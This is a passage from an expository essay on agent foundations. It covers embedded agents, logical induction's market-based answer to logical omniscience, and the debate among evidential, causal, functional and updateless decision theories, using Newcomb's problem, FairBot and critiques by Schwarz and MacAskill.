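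Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a mostly Google team that includes Hutter, take self-prediction further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper uses reflective oracles to prove that such agents can have a grain of truth about one another while still considering every computable universe.

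An agent of this kind expects other agents to resemble it. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000, so a prior that gives more weight to shorter programs gives far more weight to the world with the copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's policy always has some statistical connection to its environment. The agent's own actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do, and two identical agents can rationally cooperate where standard game theory predicts that they will betray each other.

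They also prove that these agents, given a grain of truth, converge on what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does almost as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. Those beliefs might be wrong, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation that suits the agents' real similarities. Unlike Emmy, the agents also still have unlimited computing power and exchange actions and observations with their surroundings in an orderly sequence.

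### Newton's planets again

AIXI assumes that its world is computable, which rules out a world containing a second AIXI, much as Newton's own laws ruled out the fixed sun in his one-planet model. Theorists found both faults without observations. The repairs also resemble Newton's. Reflective oracles gave the agent and its world the same computational power, the grain-of-truth theorems let such agents learn about each other, and Meulemans and colleagues put the agent into its own hypotheses. Like Newton, Demski and Garrabrant never believed their first model was true. They set AIXI up "as a bit of a foil" and hoped to understand Emmy, the embedded agent, as well as they understood Alexei, who stands outside his world.

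A protective belt consists of hypotheses, but *Embedded Agency* mostly consists of problems. A question such as "How can an agent trust its successor?" can't be false and implies nothing, unlike the hypothesis that the sun stands still, which together with Newton's laws implies something about where a planet will be. Demski and Garrabrant describe their topics as "sub-mysteries" of one central mystery, which is a reasonable way to organise research but doesn't supply a theory to adjust. In Lakatos's account, Newton also had the next model in mind, whereas Demski and Garrabrant repeatedly write that they don't know.

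The repairs have also not accumulated as Newton's did. When Newton replaced point planets with balls, he kept the moving sun. In agent foundations, a solution to one problem often relies on an idealization that solving another problem was meant to remove. Reflective oracles let agents model equally powerful agents, but only if the agents have unlimited computing power. Quantilizers limit the damage from a faulty goal, but a quantilizer that improves itself may not remain one. There is also no measure of how far AIXI is from a real agent, whereas Newton could calculate how much difference a moving sun made. Demski and Garrabrant think that several of Emmy's problems are different in kind from Alexei's, so Emmy may not be a corrected version of Alexei.

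This objection is correct about the four areas but leaves out the work done in them. Researchers use the areas to decide what to try next, so the areas belong to the positive heuristic. The protective belt consists of the proposed answers. One answer is that rational agents can be modelled as programs that share a reflective oracle, and researchers could replace this without giving up the search for a general theory of agents. Another was that Solomonoff's prior, applied to actions and observations together, is enough for an embedded agent to learn, and Wyeth and Hutter have shown one way this fails. On this reading, the belt exists but is uneven, with substantial theorems about agents that model other agents and much less about delegation or an agent's parts.

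It is also unclear whether this work belongs to the programme's protective belt. Meulemans and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant and build on MIRI's oracles, but their stated aim is to make AI systems better at learning alongside others, in settings such as negotiation. They are looking for a general theory of agents without claiming that safety depends on having one. If the hard core includes that claim, some of the most developed work on embedded agents now comes from outside the programme.

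## How does logical induction do without logical omniscience?

Emmy, the embedded agent, can't work out everything that follows from her beliefs, but standard probability theory assumes that she already has. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the problem with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it down one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is inside can assign probabilities to the chutes in the usual way. But someone who knows which machine it is may still not know where the ball will come out, because following every lever takes too long. The standard theory can't represent this second kind of uncertainty because it describes reasoners who are *logically omniscient*, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they believe.

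In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because a statement is always at least as probable as anything that implies it. If it is false, its probability must be 0. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say 1/10, which breaks the rules of probability either way. Unproved conjectures raise the same difficulty. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Bayes' theorem couldn't help them decide how much more, because if the axioms settle the conjecture, its probability had been 0 or 1 all along.

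Dutch book arguments make this worse. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if the digit is 7, gaining 90 cents, and otherwise sells the reasoner one, gaining 10 cents. The reasoner is certain to lose money only because it didn't do a long calculation first.

Logical omniscience is an old anomaly for the idealized agent. The statistician I. J. Good recognised it in 1950, and Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking both wrote about it in 1967. Theorists mostly carried on regardless, and Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the dominant theories of rational choice still assume omniscience. The anomaly also appears in what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. A perfect Bayesian compares every possible hypothesis with all the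 evidence at all times, so Einstein's theory could have gained nothing from explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about.

Agent foundations researchers had more reason than most to work on the anomaly, because an agent that is part of its world is always reasoning about things it hasn't had time to compute. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a satisfactory set of starting probabilities for logical sentences, one that a bounded reasoner could approximate. Marcus Hutter and others had defined an attractive candidate in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer could approximate it.

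### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues, then all at MIRI, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell such shares for 75 cents on day n. Three more definitions complete the picture:

- A *deductive process* releases theorems slowly. On day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.
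- A *trader* is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that agrees with the theorems released so far, as far as the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" can show.

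A trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world. Write Tᵢ for its trades on day i and W for a plausible world, and collect all the values that the trader's position could have, on every day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that the trader risks only a fixed amount but can gain without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

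Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on it pays 50 cents a day for a share worth $1. These prices therefore fail the test.

A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each cost $5. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

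Garrabrant and colleagues present their logical induction criterion as a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. The bookmaker can use only strategies that an efficient program can generate, so it can't calculate an arbitrarily distant digit of pi before it bets. And the reasoner fails only if its losses grow without limit while the bookmaker's own risk doesn't, so it can lose 90 cents on one digit and still meet the criterion.

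### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every combination of a program and a time limit, and treats a program that overruns its limit as making no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
2. Limit their budgets. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders whenever they might bring its losses above b in a plausible world.
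3. Combine the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k.
4. Find prices for day n at which the firm's trades gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The third step reduces infinitely many opponents to one, the firm. All the copies together can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would gain without limit even after the weighting, and the others couldn't lose enough to cancel that gain, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the fourth step keeps the firm's total gain below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

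A simple case shows what the fourth step does. Imagine that only the first two traders on the list are interested in a certain sentence, and that neither is close to its budget. At price p, the first orders 0.8 − p shares and the second orders 0.2 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their copies have total weights of ½ and ¼, so the firm orders

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p

This is zero when p is 0.6. At 60 cents, the first trader's copies buy a tenth of a share and the second's sell a tenth. The price is an average of the two traders' opinions, with twice as much weight on the first. If the second trader keeps losing money, the limits on its budget shrink its orders and the price moves towards the first trader's opinion.

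To price many sentences at once, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here the map raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, without going above $1 or below $0. At a fixed point, the firm can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds one close enough to such a point.

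The theorem requires continuity, so traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above leaves no price at which the market can settle. If the trader instead shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither.

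Garrabrant and colleagues see their algorithm as related to Solomonoff's predictor, with traders in place of programs that generate the world. Unlike those programs, a trader can bet on one pattern and ignore the rest, much as Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses can describe one pattern and leave the rest unspecified.

### The digits of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues define φₙ as the sentence "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. They don't use the nth digit because an efficient trader has time to calculate it by day n. Ack(n, n) grows so fast that at n = 4 it is already too large to write out in full, so checking φₙ is infeasible for a very long time even though the sentence is short.

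Suppose the price of φₙ on day n kept returning to 15 cents. A trader could sell a share each time. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, then out of every ten shares it keeps 15 cents on nine and loses 85 cents on one, a gain of 50 cents. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, it could buy instead, and for every ten shares it would gain 95 cents once and lose 5 cents nine times, which also comes to 50 cents. The trader has to wait for the deductive process to settle its earlier bets before it makes many new ones, or its risk would grow without limit. But the criterion sets no deadline, so it can afford to wait. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so neither of these situations can continue, and

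Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/10

This result assumes that the digits are *pseudorandom*, meaning that no efficient rule for selecting digits, even one that uses the market's own prices, picks out an infinite set in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Nobody has proved this about pi. If the digits do have a pattern that can be computed efficiently, some trader will bet on it and the prices will come to reflect it.

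The price of each individual share still ends up at $0 or $1 once the deductive process reaches that digit.

### Other theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties the same way, by supposing that a property fails and describing a trader that would then get rich.

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey all the laws of probability, but this is a modest achievement, because Demski's 2012 algorithm already had that property.

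More impressively, prices can become accurate long before proofs arrive. Take a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program to the end proves it for any single input, but may take an enormous time. An efficient program can list the claims "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" in order, and the price of the nth claim on day n tends to $1 however long the slow program takes. The prices of the three possible outputs also come to add up to $1, even while nobody can tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

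Logical inductors are also calibrated, in that 80% of the sentences priced at about 80 cents turn out to be true in the long run, provided that this proportion settles down. It may not settle down if the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true if some distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but it looks much too low in the middle of a true cluster of a billion, because well over half of the sentences so far have been true. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the record keeps returning to good calibration.

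Finally, a logical inductor trusts its future self. Very roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Löb's theorem had prevented an agent that relies on proof from approving a successor that reasons as it does. A logical inductor avoids the paradox because it trusts its later prices only approximately. Let φ say "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". Given a later price of exactly 50 cents, φ is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near 0. Given a later price extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about one half. An inductor for Peano arithmetic also comes to expect no contradiction in proofs of any computable length, although it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. This is progress on the Löbian obstacle for beliefs, but not for the decision to build a successor.

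### What the theorems leave open

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is very wasteful because it simulates ever more traders and searches for prices by trial and error. The theorems also describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long it takes. For example, one theorem states that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to zero on the 23rd day.

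No computable method can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also meet a condition that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. Under this condition, a reasoner who has seen every example of a true generalization should become certain of it. Logicians are still studying what computable inductive logics cannot do, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026).

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a particular task. The theory therefore can't be used to predict what a given machine could work out in a given time.

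### From beliefs to actions

Logical induction also isn't a method for making decisions. It doesn't choose which questions deserve more thought, and it doesn't resolve the 0/0 that Emmy gets for any action she is certain not to take. Garrabrant and colleagues set such values to 1 for convenience, on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent choosing between $5 and $10 were already sure it would take the $10, this convention would make it certain that it would get a million dollars if it took the $5, and also certain that it would get nothing if it took the $5.

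Oesterheld and colleagues deal with decisions more directly. Their theory also does without logical omniscience, but its hypotheses are about rewards rather than the truth of sentences. Roughly, a rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards they predict. Say an agent must choose each day between 20 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of pi, different each day, is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average reward of 50 cents. The agent tries it, gets about 10 cents a time and stops relying on it. Another recommends the 20 cents and correctly predicts that reward. The agent learns to take the 20 cents without calculating any digits or assigning them probabilities.

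This seems a natural counterpart to logical induction, with broken promises in place of lost bets. It also suits embedded agents, because Oesterheld and colleagues meant it to avoid the contradictions that arise when an omniscient agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent. They prove a folk theorem (a result in game theory about which outcomes repeated play can support) for the strategies that several such agents can settle on. But an agent that learns by testing can still make the security guard's mistake, at least when others can read its program.

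More recently, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends logical induction for agents that can read one another's programs. An agent that relies on proof either proves within its time limit that the other will cooperate or fails to. An agent with a logical inductor could instead grow gradually more confident as the search continues.

### Does the change add content?

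Logical induction has much in its favour as a change to the protective belt. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea that nobody can exploit a rational reasoner's probabilities, but changed the assumption about how clever the exploiter is. The old theory is a limiting case of the new one, because the prices obey the laws of probability if the algorithm runs forever. This meets Lakatos's demand that a new theory keep the successes of the one before. The new theory also has consequences in cases where the old one gave absurd answers. For example, it sets a price of 1/10 for a distant digit.

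"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner and shows that its algorithm has 12 of them. Its designers aimed for only two, that a computer can run it and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. The other ten followed without being added one at a time. The designers took this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic, just as the many consequences of the original Dutch book standard support ordinary probability theory. This is the best reason to think that the change is more than a patch, although they drew up the list themselves and admitted that people could disagree about how well the algorithm meets some of its items.

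The theorem about the 23rd day supports the opposite view. Every real reasoner violates the old standard, but no finite record of a reasoner's beliefs, however foolish, can show that it fails the new one, because it might improve later. Applied to actual machines, the logical induction criterion therefore rules out nothing observable, as one would expect of a change that only protects the programme's core.

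A defender can point out that the criterion is adjustable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that giving traders less time would produce cruder inductors that run faster. Their algorithm also sets a definite price for every sentence on every day, which the criterion does not. But a theory with content about real systems would have to do more. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes the goal as a theory of bounded reasoning predictive enough that researchers could skip any machine-learning experiment whose result it predicts. In 2020 logical induction did not yet provide the bounds and estimates this would require.

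Lakatos would probably have sided with the critics on this point. Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, the project he first called degenerating, also assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Garrabrant and colleagues trace one of their 17 requirements to Carnap, the rule against being certain of anything that nobody has proved. They did solve a problem that had troubled probability theorists since at least 1950, and the solution has mathematical consequences that its predecessor lacked. But its relevance to any machine that someone might build still depends on results about finite time.

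## Why did the programme need new decision theories?

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act on them. The standard way to turn beliefs into actions is to maximise expected utility. This was enough for the delivery robot, which weighted each outcome by its probability given the road it took, because the state of the roads didn't depend on how the robot chose. But someone may have read another agent's program and predicted its choice, or another machine may be running a copy of the program. "The probability of the outcome given the action" can then mean several things, and the agent's choice depends on which meaning it uses.

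Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule with the gap showing:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here x is what the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that outcome o happens in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The hooked arrow has no definite meaning until someone explains how to construct that case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999 that any agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain axioms will want to maximise this sum, but his theorem doesn't specify how to construct the hypothetical case.

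### Three readings of the arrow

Philosophers had already developed evidential and causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares added functional decision theory.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): pick the a that maximises E[V | x, a]. The agent treats its own action as a piece of news and updates everything it believes accordingly.
- Causal decision theory (CDT): pick the a that maximises E[V | x, do(a)]. The agent imagines reaching in and setting its action to a. It recalculates whatever the action would cause and leaves everything else alone.
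- Functional decision theory (FDT): pick the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)], where P is the agent's beliefs and G is a graph of what depends on what. The agent imagines that its decision procedure outputs a when given these inputs, and recalculates everything that depends on that output.

To explain this last kind of dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Anyone who sees one display 7,336 can be fairly sure what the other displays, although neither affects the other. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and a green one would have given the same answer. In its hypothetical cases, an FDT agent keeps connections like the one between the two answers and drops coincidences like the shared colour.

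### Newcomb's problem

The three theories do not all give the same answer to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left B empty if she expected it to take both.

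For an EDT agent, taking one box is good evidence that the box is full:

- Only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the predictor has left and that nothing the agent does now can change what is in B. If p is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth $1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth more whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds B empty and gets $1,000.

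An FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent but for a different reason. An accurate prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure outputs, so when the agent imagines that output changing, it imagines the contents of the box changing too, without believing that its choice sends a signal into the past.

### When good news is worthless

Evidential decision theory (EDT) handles Newcomb's problem without the graph, but the graph is needed for other problems. The traditional case against EDT involves a lesion that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that case badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They argue against EDT with a case about a blackmail letter instead.

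A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. On receiving it, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so it pays the $1,000.

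But paying does nothing about termites. Suppose the chance of an infestation is 10%. Before any letter arrives, the two policies are worth:

- Always pay: 0.1 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.9 × (−$1,000) = −$100,900
- Never pay: 0.1 × (−$1,000,000) = −$100,000

The FDT agent refuses, because its decision affects whether it gets a letter but not whether it has termites. A CDT agent refuses too.

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when the agent already knows how things have turned out. In a puzzle from Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once they were safe in the city, so she almost always leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay even then, so she almost always rescues it. If dying is equivalent to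 losing $1,000,000, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for one that wouldn't.

Given the chance, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. Some philosophers aren't troubled by this. It is a more serious defect for researchers who want to prove things about self-modifying machines, because a theorem about CDT agents wouldn't cover the machine after it had rewritten itself.

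### Deciding before looking

Wei Dai had proposed the underlying idea in 2009 as *updateless decision theory*, or UDT. An updateless agent picks the policy that does best on average according to its starting probabilities, then carries it out whatever it later observes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies rather than single actions.

The standard illustration is a game called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has just seen tails has nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that learning the result changes nothing for an updateless agent, because its decision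 still counts in both the heads world and the tails world.

### Programs that read each other

A program that can read another program's source code is a less contrived predictor than one with magical accuracy. The economist's version of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, mutual cooperation might give each player 2, mutual defection might give each 1, and a lone defector might get 3 while the other gets 0.

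In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. If the programs instead simulate each other, neither finishes, as in Matching Pennies.

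*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect both to defect because each needs a proof about the other first. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ again mean "there is a proof that".

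1. By the way the programs work, □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
4. Each program finds its proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem makes cooperation possible here, although it also prevented an agent from approving a successor like itself. The programs can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or somewhat different axioms. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

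FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this weakness. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They defend defecting against unconditional cooperators from the charge of meanness by arguing that a cold virus could be said to cooperate by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

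No program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any two programs in this family that behave differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They also ask whether their theorems mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round of the dilemma, and answer "no, not yet", because real agents rarely exchange source code reliably and the proofs may take impossibly long to find. The 2016 paper addresses part of this problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, rederives FairBot's cooperation and treats a pair of FairBots as an equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, FairBot can't prove that the program will cooperate, so it defects too, and the player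 who switched gets 1 instead of 2.

### The five-and-ten problem

A proof that makes itself true can also lead an agent to a worse choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an embedded agent must choose between $5 and $10. It takes the $5 because it has a proof that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and the proof is valid because the agent acts on it.

FairBot relies on the same loop, but its designers chose which proof it looks for, and that proof leads to a good result. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that looks for any proof about its options and then takes the better one will do well or badly depending on which proofs it finds first. Experience may not correct the mistake either, because an agent that never takes the $10 never sees what it would have got.

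EDT agents can fall into a similar trap without proving anything. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it decided, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent is nearly sure that it will take the $1, taking the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray, so it values that option at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1, as it expected.

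CDT and FDT agents avoid this problem by imagining an intervention instead of conditioning on their action as evidence. A CDT agent imagines changing a physical event, which could have gone otherwise, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of a mathematical function, which could not have been different.

### If the algorithm had a different output

A fixed function has one output for each input. If FDT's output in Newcomb's problem is "one box", then "FDT outputs two boxes" is mathematically false, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159. The FDT agent still has to work out what the world would be like if FDT did output two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT is that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula also takes the graph G as given. Pearl, whose *do* operator they borrow, explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment,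 but nobody has done the same for a graph of logical dependence.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His most serious complaint is that nobody has a good model for supposing something impossible. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could block these inferences by staying certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing an output that they rule out, but then its probabilities would no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same when the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem.

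William MacAskill, another philosopher, makes the same point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He adds that there may be no fact about which algorithm a machine is running. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators compute the same sums, but otherwise they compute different ones. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm could depend on a similar choice of notation.

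Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this in advance. They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if its own output did. This reply is reasonable for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, because it can treat each output as an open question, much as a logical inductor treats a distant digit of pi. But the five-and-ten problem arises when an agent already knows its own choice, like a mathematician who has already proved the conjecture.

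They also argue that CDT has the same problem, because it asks people to imagine a different action while holding the agent's decision function fixed. Schwarz denies this, saying that when he imagines someone taking one box, he also imagines their decision function outputting one box. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that a causal theorist never has to imagine an agent doing one thing when the initial conditions determine that it does another. CDT has problems, but the critics seem to be right that it can be stated without impossible worlds.

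MacAskill's other objection is that FDT's advice depends on how the predictor works. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. In that case she isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT agents should treat her success as only a correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested in reply that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill thinks accepting it would remove much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods. The concession matters less to people who care mainly about machines whose code others can copy and run.

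### Burning to death for $100

MacAskill's best-known example doesn't rely on any obscurity about impossible worlds. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box visibly contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if they take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, wrote a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. The agent is alone in the universe, and the situation will never recur.

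The FDT agent takes the left box. A policy of taking it leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise saves $100, so the policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He thinks an agent that is certain of each option's outcome should take the better one, and that any acceptable theory has to respect this. Schwarz gives a milder case, in which someone could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. An FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer is reliable enough, since agents that refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

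Defenders reply, in the discussion under Schwarz's post and elsewhere, that FDT agents almost never find themselves in these situations and do better on average. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. They grant that someone could punish agents just for using FDT, and claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

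Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks the better test is how a theory performs in a wide range of problems, however the agent got into them, and that CDT usually wins by that standard. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are unclear about whether they are judging acts, agents or decision procedures. Once someone chooses which of these to judge, much of the dispute goes away, because both sides can calculate the payoffs. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and suggests renaming the LessWrong theories "commitment theory", on the grounds that they were never rivals to CDT.

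Yudkowsky and Soares do have their own counterexample to CDT. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. A CDT agent that expects to stay wants to flee, and as soon as it expects to flee it wants to stay. If it settles at about a 50% chance of doing each, it acts as though its chance of survival were about one half, although it knows that Death will find it. So it won't pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it a real 50% chance of surviving. Soares and Ben Levinstein named their paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* after the story. Schwarz answers in general terms that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

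He also suggests that engineers could instead keep CDT and change what the agent wants. Suppose twins each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess, but if only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. If each minds the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent makes the total two years instead of ten when the other is silent, and the total is ten either way when the other confesses. Neither twin then needs a new decision theory to stay silent. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises, though someone who expects machines to read one another's code has less reason to agree.

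### Dai's doubts

Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalls that it looked like a clear advance in its early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the open ones would stay open for so long. People can care about what happens to them in particular, but UDT doesn't allow for such values. People also don't know their own source code, so it isn't clear how they should reason about what else depends on their decisions. Dai has mostly stopped working on the subject.

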